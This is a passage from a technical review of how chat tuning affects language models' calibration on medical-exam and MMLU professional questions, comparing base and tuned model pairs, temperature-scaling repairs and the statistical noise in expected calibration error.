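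Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues call Gemma-3-27B the "base model" of MedGemma-27B because Google made MedGemma by training Gemma further on medical material. Gemma-3-27B is already chat-tuned, so it is not a base model in the sense used here, and the comparison isolates the effect of medical tuning. Over all eight exams, medical tuning lowered ECE by 0.026 and accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. MedGemma's confidence was generally lower, but AUROC was unchanged, meaning its confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

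Scaling with a single temperature can correct much of this kind of overconfidence. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested two open chat models of about seven billion parameters on medical exam questions in both languages. ECE ranged from 0.242 to 0.486, and temperature scaling reduced it by 82% to 93%. Anthropic's 2022 experiment with a single temperature had a similar result on general questions. Mariya did not test the base models, so it is unclear whether they were overconfident before tuning.

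### Self-reported confidence in GPT-5 and its contemporaries

Some commercial models do not provide letter probabilities. Bentegeac and colleagues had to exclude Claude and Gemini for this reason, and studies that include such models usually rely on stated confidence.

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, tested six commercial models on 2,000 MedMCQA questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Each model first explained and gave its answer. A second prompt repeated the question and answer and asked for a confidence score from 0 ("definitely uncertain") to 100 ("definitely certain"). Averaged over the specialties, expected calibration error (ECE) was lowest for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.060) and GPT-5 (0.063) and highest for GPT-4o (0.127). Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model, at 90.4%, but ranked fifth in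 calibration, with an ECE of 0.094, because it was overconfident.

Small samples inflate these figures. A perfectly calibrated model that is right 90% of the time would show an ECE of about 0.02 on 100 questions if all its answers fell into one bin, and about 0.05 if they were spread evenly over four. Much of the error for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 could therefore be noise. The differences between specialties may also be partly noise. The average ECE over the six models ranged from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. The figure for social and preventive medicine is large enough to take seriously, and Boie and colleagues found systematic overconfidence there, but they did not control for question difficulty.

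Jaworski, Dolata and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4o*, gave the two models 120 questions from a Polish specialist exam in gastroenterology and asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Both models' confidence averaged about 9.4, while GPT-4o answered 85.0% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 86.7%. The researchers used the ChatGPT website and report no ECE, but they published every answer. GPT-5 rated its confidence at 10 on just over half of the questions and was right on about 92% of those. It gave a rating of 8 or less on 13 questions and was right on seven. These figures include two questions that the exam board later withdrew, which count as wrong regardless of the answer. GPT-5's ratings therefore gave some warning of errors, although it seldom used the lower part of the scale.

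### GPT-6 Luna's underconfidence

In October 2026, one recent model erred in the opposite direction. *Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 172 rheumatology questions from the MIR, in Spanish and English. It also used 52 written case descriptions, mostly of rare diseases, each with a list of candidate diagnoses that included the right one.

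The study obtained probabilities from its two OpenAI models in different ways. GPT-6 Luna answered through the Decisions API, which entered beta testing on October 6, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). The API returns a probability for each permitted option without writing any text. GPT-6 Sol wrote out a probability for every option, and the researchers rescaled these to sum to one. Luna's figures are therefore closer to answer-letter confidence, while Sol's are stated confidence. The table gives Sol's results at medium reasoning effort.

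| Model and questions | Mean confidence | Accuracy (95% interval) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, exam in Spanish | 0.928 | 97.7% (94.2–99.1) | 0.049 |
| GPT-6 Luna, exam in English | 0.914 | 97.7% (94.2–99.1) | 0.062 |
| GPT-6 Luna, case descriptions | 0.703 | 63.5% (49.9–75.2) | 0.113 |
| GPT-6 Sol, exam in Spanish | 0.988 | 99.4% (96.8–99.9) | 0.016 |
| GPT-6 Sol, exam in English | 0.988 | 99.4% (96.8–99.9) | 0.014 |
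| GPT-6 Sol, case descriptions | 0.814 | 76.9% (63.9–86.3) | 0.074 |

On the exam questions, Luna's average confidence is below the entire interval for its accuracy in both languages, so its underconfidence is probably not due to chance. One of its four errors may not be an error. The official key from 2011–2012 gives physical activity as the best way to prevent hip fractures, while Luna, Sol and several other models chose bisphosphonates, a class of bone-strengthening drugs. If the key is out of date, Luna was even more underconfident than the table shows.

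Underconfidence also creates extra work. If a hospital had accepted only answers with a probability of at least 0.90, doctors would have had to review 37 of Luna's Spanish answers to catch three errors.

On the case descriptions, Luna's average confidence was seven points higher than its accuracy, but with only 52 cases the difference could be chance. Luna was underconfident on the exam questions but clearly not on these harder cases. A fixed softening of its probabilities, chosen to suit questions of medium difficulty, could produce this pattern, but this is only a guess because OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture behind those probabilities.

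Other recent models were clearly overconfident on harder medical questions. For *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions in which familiar wording points to a wrong answer. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which suggests bleeding in the brain, but was born without a brain. To estimate confidence, the researchers asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and measured how much the answers agreed. The best four models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were overconfident and scored between 48% and 52%, compared with 66% for five physicians.

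The method used to measure a model's confidence can affect the result as much as the difficulty of the questions. Madrid-García and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B, asking it to write a probability for each option. On the Spanish exam questions, the probability it gave its chosen answer averaged 0.62, close to its accuracy of 64%. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues had read the same model's option probabilities directly on the wider MIR, where its confidence averaged 0.91 and its accuracy was 62%. The two tests used different questions and ran the model at different numerical precision, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of almost 0.3 in confidence. The written probabilities were less useful for catching errors, with an AUROC of 0.57 compared with 0.76 for the direct ones.

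### Inferring the calibration gap from a chat-tuned model alone

A study of chat-tuned models can show how far users should trust those models' confidence. It can also set an upper limit on how much chat tuning harms calibration. The calibration gap cannot be larger than the chat-tuned model's ECE, because the base model's ECE cannot be negative.

For Gemma-3-27B on the older MIR exams, this limit is 0.234. The true gap could be smaller, or negative if the base model was worse calibrated than the chat-tuned model. GPT-6 Luna's ECE gives a tighter limit of about 0.05 to 0.06 on its exam questions, assuming the Decisions API reports the chat-tuned model's own probabilities.

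A low limit is less reassuring when the questions are easy. A model that is right 97.7% of the time can be overconfident by at most 0.023 on average. Exams that the best models answer almost perfectly can still reveal underconfidence, as they did with Luna, but they can't reveal much overconfidence. GPT-4 was much better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on the USMLE sets, and GPT-5 was better calibrated than GPT-4o on MedMCQA, but both newer models also made fewer errors, which left less room for overconfidence. These improvements therefore do not show that developers have learned to tune models without damaging their calibration.

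Outside researchers are also losing access to log-probabilities, the easiest measure to compare between base and chat-tuned models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without support for them, so even researchers with access to Astra's base model could not use the API to compare its answer-letter confidence with that of the released version.

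## Open-weight model pairs on the medical, legal and accounting subjects of MMLU

Meta, Google, Alibaba and 01.AI have published both base and chat-tuned versions of their Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Yi models, so outside researchers can compare the calibration of the two versions. Several studies have tested such pairs on MMLU, and all found that the chat-tuned models are overconfident and the base models are much better calibrated. But no published study appears to give the expected calibration error (ECE) of both models in a pair for professional medicine, clinical knowledge, professional law and professional accounting.

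### Results on MMLU as a whole

Luo and colleagues tested pairs from the Llama-3, Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Yi-1.5 families, and a few others. They measured confidence in the answer letters, calculated a ten-bin expected calibration error (ECE) for the top answer in each of the 57 subjects, and averaged the results. They repeated this with five wordings of the prompt.

In the paper's calibration plots for four model pairs, the base models are fairly well calibrated, while the chat-tuned models' confidence is well above their accuracy. The chat-tuned Gemma-3-12B-Instruct had an average ECE of 0.237. The paper reports base-model ECEs only for medical entrance questions, not for MMLU, so we can say only that chat tuning raised Gemma's ECE by at most 0.237.

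Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report results for both models in the Llama 3.1 8B pair described earlier and in five other pairs. The results for the chat-tuned models again cover both prompt formats.

| Model pair | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat-tuned (chat format) | ECE, base | ECE, chat-tuned (plain prompt) | ECE, chat-tuned (chat format) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
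| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

The calibration gap is positive for every pair. It averages 0.131 with the plain prompt and 0.158 in chat format, so most of it comes from the tuning rather than the format. The gap also varies widely between developers. With the plain prompt, tuning added 0.02 to the ECE of the larger Llama and 0.12 to that of the larger Gemma.

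The reported errors fit top-answer scoring much better than the all-option scoring the paper describes. Gemma 3 27B got 25.5% of the questions wrong in chat format. Even if it had put all its probability on one option every time, its all-option ECE would have been at most about 0.13, half its error rate. The reported value is 0.245, close to the top-answer limit of 0.255. The Brier scores also fit top-answer scoring better. The base Gemma 3 4B scored 0.197, and if all four options counted, a model that gave each option 25% would do better than that. The table is therefore probably comparable with the results of Luo and colleagues, without adjusting for the factor of two between the scoring methods.

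In chat format, the ECE of each chat-tuned Gemma is about equal to its error rate, which means its confidence is close to 100% on nearly every question. Such a model would have a higher ECE in law than in an easier subject only because it got more law questions wrong.

The sample also seems to be small. The paper does not give the number of questions, but 15 of its 18 reported accuracies correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 285. That would be five questions from each of the 57 subjects, far too few to break the results down by subject.

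### The effect of the prompt on base models

A base model can look badly calibrated if the prompt doesn't make clear that a letter should come next. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) compared Llama with Vicuna, a chat model that outside researchers made from it, and Llama 2 with Meta's own chat version. Without solved examples, the base models were underconfident on MMLU. They put much of their probability on tokens other than the option letters, and the study used the letter's probability without rescaling it.

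Five solved examples largely removed the problem in the base models, as did ending the prompt with an opening bracket, which a letter naturally follows. The chat-tuned models were overconfident with or without examples. He et al. conclude that a model can be uncertain about both which answer is right and what form the reply should take. Examples resolve the uncertainty about form and leave a base model's uncertainty about the answer mostly unchanged. Chat tuning changes the model's uncertainty about the answer, so examples do not restore its calibration.

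They also used MMLU's validation questions to track the confidence of two 7-billion-parameter models as they were tuned. One was a Llama model, whose confidence rose during both instruction tuning and the reinforcement learning that followed. The other was Zephyr, which other researchers made from Mistral 7B. Its confidence stayed the same during instruction tuning and rose sharply during direct preference optimization (DPO). The instruction-tuned Mistral was the only tuned model in the study that kept its base model's calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern in Mistral 7B by sampling answers, so the result does not depend on using answer letters.

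Recent base models may have seen instruction-style questions and answers during pretraining. If so, they are partly tuned already, and the calibration gap between them and their chat-tuned versions would understate the full effect of teaching a model to act as an assistant.

Answer-letter probabilities are also limited because, even when well calibrated, they may favor an answer that the model would not have written. This problem affects base models more. *Beyond Probabilities* (Lyu, Wu and Aji, 2024) compared the most probable letter with the answer a model gave when it could write freely. On MMLU, the two matched 69% of the time for the base Llama 2 7B and 81% for its chat version, and 76% and 85% for the 70-billion-parameter models. Mistral 7B was an exception, with 44% for the base model and 39% for the tuned one.

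### Fitting a chat-tuned model's temperature to its base model

The method that Luo and colleagues use to repair a chat-tuned model without labelled questions is called Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA). It works as follows:

1. Give both models the same unlabelled questions and record the probability each assigns to every option.
2. Keep the questions on which both models choose the same answer and discard the rest.
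3. Find the one temperature that brings the chat-tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's on the questions that remain.
4. Divide the chat-tuned model's logits by that temperature whenever it answers a new question.

In the third step, closeness means a low Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For one question it is

D(T) = Σₖ pₖ × log(pₖ / qₖ(T))

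where pₖ is the base model's probability for option k and qₖ(T) is the chat-tuned model's probability after scaling with temperature T. The divergence is zero when the two sets are identical. The method averages it over the questions and chooses the temperature with the lowest average.

A hypothetical example shows why the second step matters. Suppose that on each of two questions the chat-tuned model assigns a probability of 0.97 to option A and 0.01 to each of the other three options. On the first question, the base model assigns 0.70 to A and 0.10 to each of the others. Applying a temperature of about 2.4 to the chat-tuned model makes its probabilities on that question match the base model's exactly.

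On the second question the base model prefers B, giving it 0.60, A 0.20 and the other two options 0.10 each. Temperature scaling can't lower the chat-tuned model's probability for A to match the base model's 0.20, because it keeps A in first place and so can't take it below 0.25, the value at which all four options are equal. Raising the temperature always improves the fit, so no finite temperature is best.

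Fitting one temperature to both questions gives about 5.1, which lowers the probability of A to 0.45 on each. If the base model is calibrated, confidence in the first answer should be 0.70, so the chat-tuned model has gone from overconfident to underconfident. Luo and colleagues saw this with Yi-1.5-9B-Chat on two MMLU subjects, computer security and college chemistry. When they fitted the temperature only to questions on which the two models disagreed, it kept rising during fitting.

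The base model's confidence is also the wrong target for the chat-tuned model on these questions, because it reflects how often the base model's own answer is right, and the chat-tuned model has given a different one. Chat tuning usually raises accuracy on MMLU, so a chat-tuned model with the same average confidence as a perfectly calibrated base model would usually be underconfident. The gap would equal the accuracy that tuning added, about six percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B.

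### How far the repair works

The table gives results for ten chat-tuned models, averaged over the 57 subjects. For Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, the method lowered the average ECE from 23.68% to 8.60%, while temperature scaling with labelled answers lowered it to 9.75%.

| Chat-tuned model | ECE before scaling | Temperature from base model | Temperature from labelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
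| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.210 | 0.080 | 0.087 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.178 | 0.095 | 0.083 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B | 0.200 | 0.086 | 0.085 |
| Yi-1.5-6B-Chat | 0.247 | 0.092 | 0.090 |
| Yi-1.5-9B-Chat | 0.220 | 0.088 | 0.086 |
| Yi-1.5-34B-Chat | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0.249 | 0.093 | 0.086 |

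The method without labels did better on four models and the method with labels on six, and they never differed by more than about 0.012. The method with labels can do worse because the researchers fitted a separate temperature for each subject on MMLU's validation questions, which average only about 27 per subject. With so few questions, the result depends heavily on which answers happened to be right. The method without labels instead uses the base model's full set of probabilities for each question, which doesn't depend on which answers were right.

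A single temperature per subject removes more than half of the calibration error in most of these models, so much of their overconfidence is the uniform stretching that Kadavath and colleagues found in Anthropic's 2022 model. Part of it also depends on the order of the options. When Luo and colleagues shuffled the options and averaged the probabilities, Gemma's ECE fell to 0.139 without temperature scaling. For eight of the ten models, stated confidence had a higher ECE than the probabilities of the answer letters.

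Discarding every disagreement is crude, because the chat-tuned model tends to be less reliable on those questions. In *SupportCal*, a study by a different group, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) put the disagreements back a few at a time. Calibration on medical entrance questions and maths word problems was best with roughly half of them included and got worse as the share approached 100%.

Their method gives each disagreement a weight between 0 and 1. They divide the base model's probability for the chat-tuned model's answer by its probability for its top answer. In the example above, this is 0.20/0.60, or about 0.33. They then multiply this ratio by its average over other base models of similar size, so a disagreement counts for more when several base models give the chat-tuned model's answer a probability close to that of their top answer. On the maths problems, the method lowered the average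 ECE over seven chat-tuned models from 0.078 to 0.057. They did not test it on MMLU.

*SupportCal* also corrects Luo and colleagues' claim that the best temperature for a question is infinite whenever the base model gives the chat-tuned model's answer less than an equal share, which is 0.25 with four options. The exact condition for a finite best temperature is that the average of the chat-tuned model's logits is larger when weighted by the base model's probabilities than when weighted equally. For example, suppose the chat-tuned model has logits of 5 for A, 4.9 for B, and 0 for C and D, while the base model gives A 0.20, B 0.70, and C and D 0.05 each. The two averages are 4.43 and 2.48, and the best temperature is about 2.3, although the base model gives A less than 0.25. In the earlier disagreement, the averages are about 0.9 and 1.1 (setting the lowest logits to zero), so no finite temperature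 is best.

Base models may be a poorer guide outside multiple-choice questions. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested five Qwen3 pairs on question sets that included maths and trivia. For every model and every set, using the base model's confidence in the chat-tuned model's output worked worse than checking how often the chat-tuned model's repeated answers agreed.

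### Published results by subject

*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) plots ECE for every MMLU subject, using base and chat-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models. One set of results comes from showing the model an answer and asking whether it is correct, and the others come from models trained further to judge answers. Because none of the plots use the models' original answer-letter probabilities, they can't show how chat tuning changed those probabilities.

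Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, measured answer-letter confidence by subject, but only for a base model, the 13-billion-parameter version of the first Llama. They tested 16 subjects, including clinical knowledge, professional medicine and professional accounting, but not law. For each question, they averaged the probabilities from ten prompts, each with a different solved example. ECE ranged from 0.01 for high-school biology to 0.07 for marketing, so it was at most 0.07 for the medical and accounting subjects. This is some evidence, from one old model, that base models are not badly calibrated in medicine or accounting.

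| Study | Models | Measure | Detail by subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Pairs from several families | Answer letters | Average over 57 subjects; base models only in plots |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Six pairs | Answer letters | None |
| He and colleagues | Llama with Vicuna, Llama 2 with its chat version | Answer letters | None |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Llama 2 and Mistral, base and chat-tuned | Judgement of a proposed answer | All 57 subjects, in plots |
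| Kumar and colleagues | One base model | Answer letters | 16 subjects, without law |

The missing comparison would take little compute, because the four professional subjects have 2,353 test questions in total and each model needs only one prediction per question. Interpreting the results would be harder, because most MMLU subjects have few test questions.

### Noise in subject-level ECE

The noise that inflated ECE in the 100-question MedMCQA specialties also affects MMLU subjects. If a bin holds 36 answers from a calibrated model with an average confidence of 0.65, about 65% of them should be right, but the actual share will vary by chance, with a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 36), or about 0.08. The average distance from the expected share is about 0.8 standard errors, or 0.06. ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's deviation, so chance deviations in different bins add up instead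 of cancelling. This is why Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call ECE estimates statistically biased.

Adding up the bins gives an approximate formula for the ECE of a perfectly calibrated model:

expected ECE ≈ (0.8 / √N) × Σₘ √(wₘ × vₘ)

where N is the number of questions, wₘ the share of answers in bin m, and vₘ the average of p × (1 − p) over the confidences p in that bin. The noise therefore shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, and four times as many questions halve it. The table applies the formula to ten bins of equal width and confidences spread evenly from 0.25 to 1.

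| MMLU test questions | Number | ECE of a perfectly calibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest subjects, such as medical genetics | 100 | 0.095 |
| Clinical knowledge | 265 | 0.058 |
| Professional medicine | 272 | 0.058 |
| Professional accounting | 282 | 0.057 |
| Professional law | 1,534 | 0.024 |
| All 57 subjects together | 14,042 | 0.008 |

The noise is smaller if the confidences cluster near 1 or fall into only a few bins. Still, the range of 0.01 to 0.07 that Kumar and colleagues found could come largely from chance, so it doesn't show that the model was better calibrated in biology than in marketing. If Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did use 285 questions, a perfectly calibrated model could have scored as high as about 0.06. Five of their six base models scored close to or below that, so the test can't distinguish them from perfectly calibrated ones.

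It also explains why the rescaled models in the table of ten all had an ECE between 0.078 and 0.095. Averaging the formula over the 57 subjects gives about 0.07, so most of the error that remained after scaling could be noise. On the much larger MedMCQA set, the same method left Llama-3-70B-Instruct with an ECE of 0.035. The error margins that Luo and colleagues report, about half a percentage point for Gemma, measure variation between five wordings of the prompt on the same questions, so they don't include this noise.

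The noise affects the two models in a pair differently. If a chat-tuned model is overconfident by 0.20 in every bin, chance raises the error in some bins and lowers it in others, so its measured ECE stays close to 0.20. But if its base model is perfectly calibrated, chance can only raise the measured ECE, to about 0.06 in professional medicine and 0.02 in professional law. The measured calibration gap would then be about 0.14 in medicine and 0.18 in law, even though tuning worsened calibration by the same amount in both. Professional law also has some wrong answer keys, which would distort the comparison further.

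Average confidence minus overall accuracy, calculated for both models on the same questions, is a simpler measure that avoids most of this bias. Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out in this measure, but chat-tuned models are mostly overconfident throughout. If one model is right and the other wrong on 20% of the questions, the change in overconfidence between them has a standard error of about 0.027 in professional medicine and 0.011 in professional law. That change would have to differ from the change on general knowledge by about five percentage points in medicine, or about two in law, for a researcher to be reasonably sure that the difference was real.

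Pooling related subjects makes smaller differences detectable. Professional medicine, clinical knowledge, college medicine, anatomy and medical genetics together have 945 test questions, enough to detect a difference of about three points. MMLU has only one accounting subject, and its 282 questions are too few to detect a difference much smaller than five points.

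## Open-weight model pairs on medical entrance questions, stage by stage

MMLU's medical subjects have too few questions to reveal modest differences in calibration. MedMCQA has many times more, and Luo and colleagues used it to test versions of one model that its developer released after successive stages of chat tuning. Their results are the clearest evidence so far of which stage worsens calibration on medical questions.

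### The MedMCQA questions

*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) contains 193,155 four-option questions from two Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training and from mock tests for them. The antibody question used earlier to illustrate the confidence measures, with the answer "polysaccharide", comes from this set. Like many MedMCQA questions, it is one line long, describes no patient and mainly tests recall. The average question has about 13 tokens.

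The questions cover 21 subjects, including dentistry, which makes up a fifth of the test set according to a breakdown in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026). Pal and colleagues put the mock questions in the training set and kept real exam questions, some from as far back as 1991, for development and testing. The best human candidates average about 90% on these exams.

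### Calibration error after each stage

The Allen Institute for AI made Tulu 3 8B from the base model Llama 3.1 8B and released three versions: one with instruction tuning only, one that adds DPO, and a final one that also adds reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Luo and colleagues measured answer-letter confidence for all three. They also tested chat models that other groups made from the older Llama 3 8B, and reported that base model's expected calibration error (ECE) too. The last two columns give the Brier score before and after they adjusted each model with a single temperature, fitted to a base model's confidence.

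| Model | Tuning | ECE | Brier score | Brier score after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None (base model) | 0.095 | | |
| Llama 3 8B, Self-Instruct | Instruction tuning on machine-written examples | 0.170 | 0.242 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3 8B, Iterative DPO | Repeated rounds of DPO | 0.233 | 0.272 | 0.214 |
| Tulu 3 8B, first version | Instruction tuning | 0.149 | 0.237 | 0.213 |
| Tulu 3 8B, second version | Instruction tuning and DPO | 0.251 | 0.282 | 0.212 |
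| Tulu 3 8B, final version | All three stages | 0.252 | 0.282 | 0.212 |

For Llama 3 8B, the calibration gap is 0.075 after instruction tuning and 0.139 after iterative DPO. In the Tulu series, DPO added 0.103 to the ECE and the final stage added almost nothing. The paper has no MedMCQA figure for Llama 3.1 8B itself. If that model is about as well calibrated as Llama 3 8B, instruction tuning added roughly 0.05, half as much as DPO.

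Before scaling, the second Tulu version has a much worse Brier score than the first. After scaling, the two scores are practically equal, so DPO left the model's answers about as accurate and its confidence about as informative as before. DPO mostly made the probabilities more extreme, which scaling can correct with a single number.

*MedLLM* (2026) shows similar stretching in a much smaller medical language model, with about 100 million parameters. The model's DPO stage raised the average log-probability margin between correct and incorrect answers from 0.10 to 0.54, so a typical correct answer went from 1.1 to 1.7 times as probable as an incorrect one. Average accuracy rose by only 1.4 percentage points, and by 1.0 on MedMCQA. The paper reports no ECE, and a model this close to guessing may not have become overconfident.

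The base models were not perfectly calibrated on MedMCQA either. Besides the Llama 3 8B result, Luo and colleagues report an ECE of 0.070 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.044 for Gemma-3-12B. If they tested on 70% of the 4,183-question development set, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of only about 0.02 by chance. The Qwen figure and its error margin are identical to the paper's entry for DeepSeek-V3 after scaling, so one of the two may be a copying error.

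### Four tuned models on a pooled test

Xiao and colleagues tested four chat-tuned models: Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B, OLMo 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. They deliberately chose badly calibrated models and left out Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B because it did fairly well in their tests. Their figures therefore show how bad calibration can get, but are a poor guide to the calibration of a typical chat model.

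Each prompt ended with the instruction "Answer with only a single letter", and the Llama models also received a system message forbidding any explanation. The ECE, measured with answer-letter confidence, was between 0.142 and 0.201.

These figures come from 2,000 test questions drawn from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA (a set of elementary science questions), so they don't measure calibration on medical questions alone. The paper gives neither a separate ECE for the medical questions nor their share of the total. For the Tulu model, Xiao and colleagues also track ECE from pretraining through instruction tuning and DPO to their own calibration fix, but they give the base and instruction-tuned values only in a plot.

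### Preference collapse

To explain the overconfidence, Xiao and colleagues draw on an earlier theory of preference training that several of them developed. The theory, presented in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024), starts from the fact that people disagree about which response is better. Standard RLHF rewards responses that people prefer and penalises the model for moving away from its starting version, called the reference model. A number β sets the strength of that penalty. This training does not aim to reproduce the proportions in which people disagree.

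For two responses, and a reward model that fits people's judgements exactly, the best solution is

tuned odds = reference odds × (people's odds)^(1/β)

where the odds are the probability of the first response divided by that of the second. DPO aims at the same solution. The table shows what the formula gives in four cases.

| People who prefer the first response | Reference model's probability for it | β | Tuned model's probability for it |
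|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 1 | 70% |
| 70% | 80% | 1 | 90% |
| 70% | 50% | 0.1 | 99.98% |
| 51% | 50% | 0.1 | 60% |

The tuned model matches people's preferences only in the first case. In the second, the reference model's leaning adds to theirs. In the third, the weak penalty lets the reward dominate. The value of 0.1 is realistic, since *MedLLM* used it. With no penalty, a 51% majority would be enough for the tuned model to choose the first response every time. Preference collapse is the extreme outcome in which the model practically ignores the minority.

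The 2025 paper argues that this tendency carries over to option letters. Tulu's results are consistent with that, since its ECE on MedMCQA rose most at the DPO stage. But the extension from written responses to letters is a conjecture, because neither paper checks whether models that collapse more on pairs of responses are also more overconfident on exam questions. The 2024 experiments, on Llama 2 7B and OPT-1.3B, used only written responses. The reference model often favoured one response overwhelmingly, and Xiao and colleagues suspected that this was partly due to differences in length, because a longer text has a lower total probability. Option letters are all one token long, so differences in length can't contribute to collapse there.

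Xiao and colleagues list Vicuna as an RLHF model, but their appendix describes only fine-tuning on about 125,000 conversations that users had shared. Its ECE was still 0.142, so if Vicuna had no preference training, something else made it overconfident.

He et al. suggest another possible cause, that a model which learns to reply in a fixed form also becomes surer of its answers. That could happen during instruction tuning too. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, blame the training objectives, an explanation that doesn't require disagreement among people. Reinforcement learning keeps adding probability to any output with even a slight advantage, and DPO rewards a widening ratio between the preferred and the rejected response.

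The 2024 paper proposes a modified form of RLHF designed to match the proportions of people's preferences. To test whether preference collapse causes the poor calibration, researchers could tune one copy of a base model with ordinary RLHF and another with the modified form, then compare the two on MedMCQA. If collapse is the cause, the second copy should be clearly better calibrated. The 2025 paper instead corrects models after tuning, on the grounds that developers often release only the finished model.

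### Repair by fine-tuning on exam questions

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 3,000 questions from the same three sets, in two versions. The first trains the model only to predict the correct letter. The penalty for each question is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that letter, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, as pretraining does. A probability of 0.25 gives a penalty of 1.4, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6.

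The second version also trains the model on the text of the questions, which raises accuracy much further, and adds a penalty for calibration error. On each pass through the data, the procedure sorts the training questions into ten bins by confidence, finds the share of correct answers in each bin, and pushes the model's top probability towards that share.

The table gives the ECE on the pooled test, with accuracy in brackets. Temperature scaling leaves accuracy unchanged.

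| Model | Before repair | Temperature scaling | Trained on letters | Trained on letters and questions, with ECE penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 (62%) | 0.113 | 0.024 (64%) | 0.090 (83%) |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 (43%) | 0.060 | 0.038 (45%) | 0.047 (60%) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 (62%) | 0.067 | 0.054 (66%) | 0.099 (85%) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 (63%) | 0.080 | 0.065 (65%) | 0.098 (83%) |

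The paper's headline result is that ECE fell from 14.22–20.10% to 2.39–6.51%. These ranges are for these four models under the letters-only version, which has no ECE penalty because adding one made little difference. The improvement gives little evidence about what caused the miscalibration, because training on labelled answers with a penalty for confident errors should reduce overconfidence wherever it came from.

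The exact figures depend on the number of bins used to calculate ECE. When the researchers used 14 bins instead of 10, the repaired Tulu model's ECE rose from 0.024 to 0.044, and on OLMo 2 temperature scaling went from worse than the letters-only repair to better.

The accuracy gains in the last column are harder to believe. They are even larger without the ECE penalty, where Vicuna goes from 43% to 83%. A model is unlikely to learn that much medicine, law and history from five passes over 3,000 questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions not used for training, Vicuna improved only from 52% to 60%. Overlap between the training and test questions could produce this pattern, and it would also make the calibration results look better.

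The penalty had erratic effects. At a low weight, it worsened ECE for all four models. At the weight used in the table, it clearly helped only Vicuna, whose ECE fell from 0.122 to 0.047, and every model lost accuracy. At a higher weight, ECE fell below 0.04 for the other three, but accuracy fell to 39–49% across all four.

### The claimed conflict between accuracy and calibration

Xiao and colleagues interpret these losses as a sign of a general limit on how accurate a perfectly calibrated model can be. The limit is the accuracy of the most accurate model that a given architecture could produce with an ECE of exactly zero. A model above this limit can't be perfectly calibrated. They place most preference-trained models below it, where a model can in principle become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy.

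The second half of this claim is true by definition, since the threshold is the highest accuracy that any perfectly calibrated model reaches. The claim's importance depends on where the threshold lies, which the researchers do not determine. Two of their theorems assume that a model can represent any set of probabilities. In that case the threshold is 100%, because a model that is always right and always certain has an ECE of zero.

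A model can also easily get around the limit when ECE counts only the top answer, by keeping all its answers and reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in each. The results therefore show that this particular training procedure traded accuracy for calibration, but they give no reason to think that a model must become less calibrated when chat tuning makes it more accurate.

### Earlier evidence against instruction tuning

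Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion in an older study, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. They tuned the base model LLaMA 7B themselves and found that instruction tuning worsened its calibration, while the RLHF that followed did no significant further harm.

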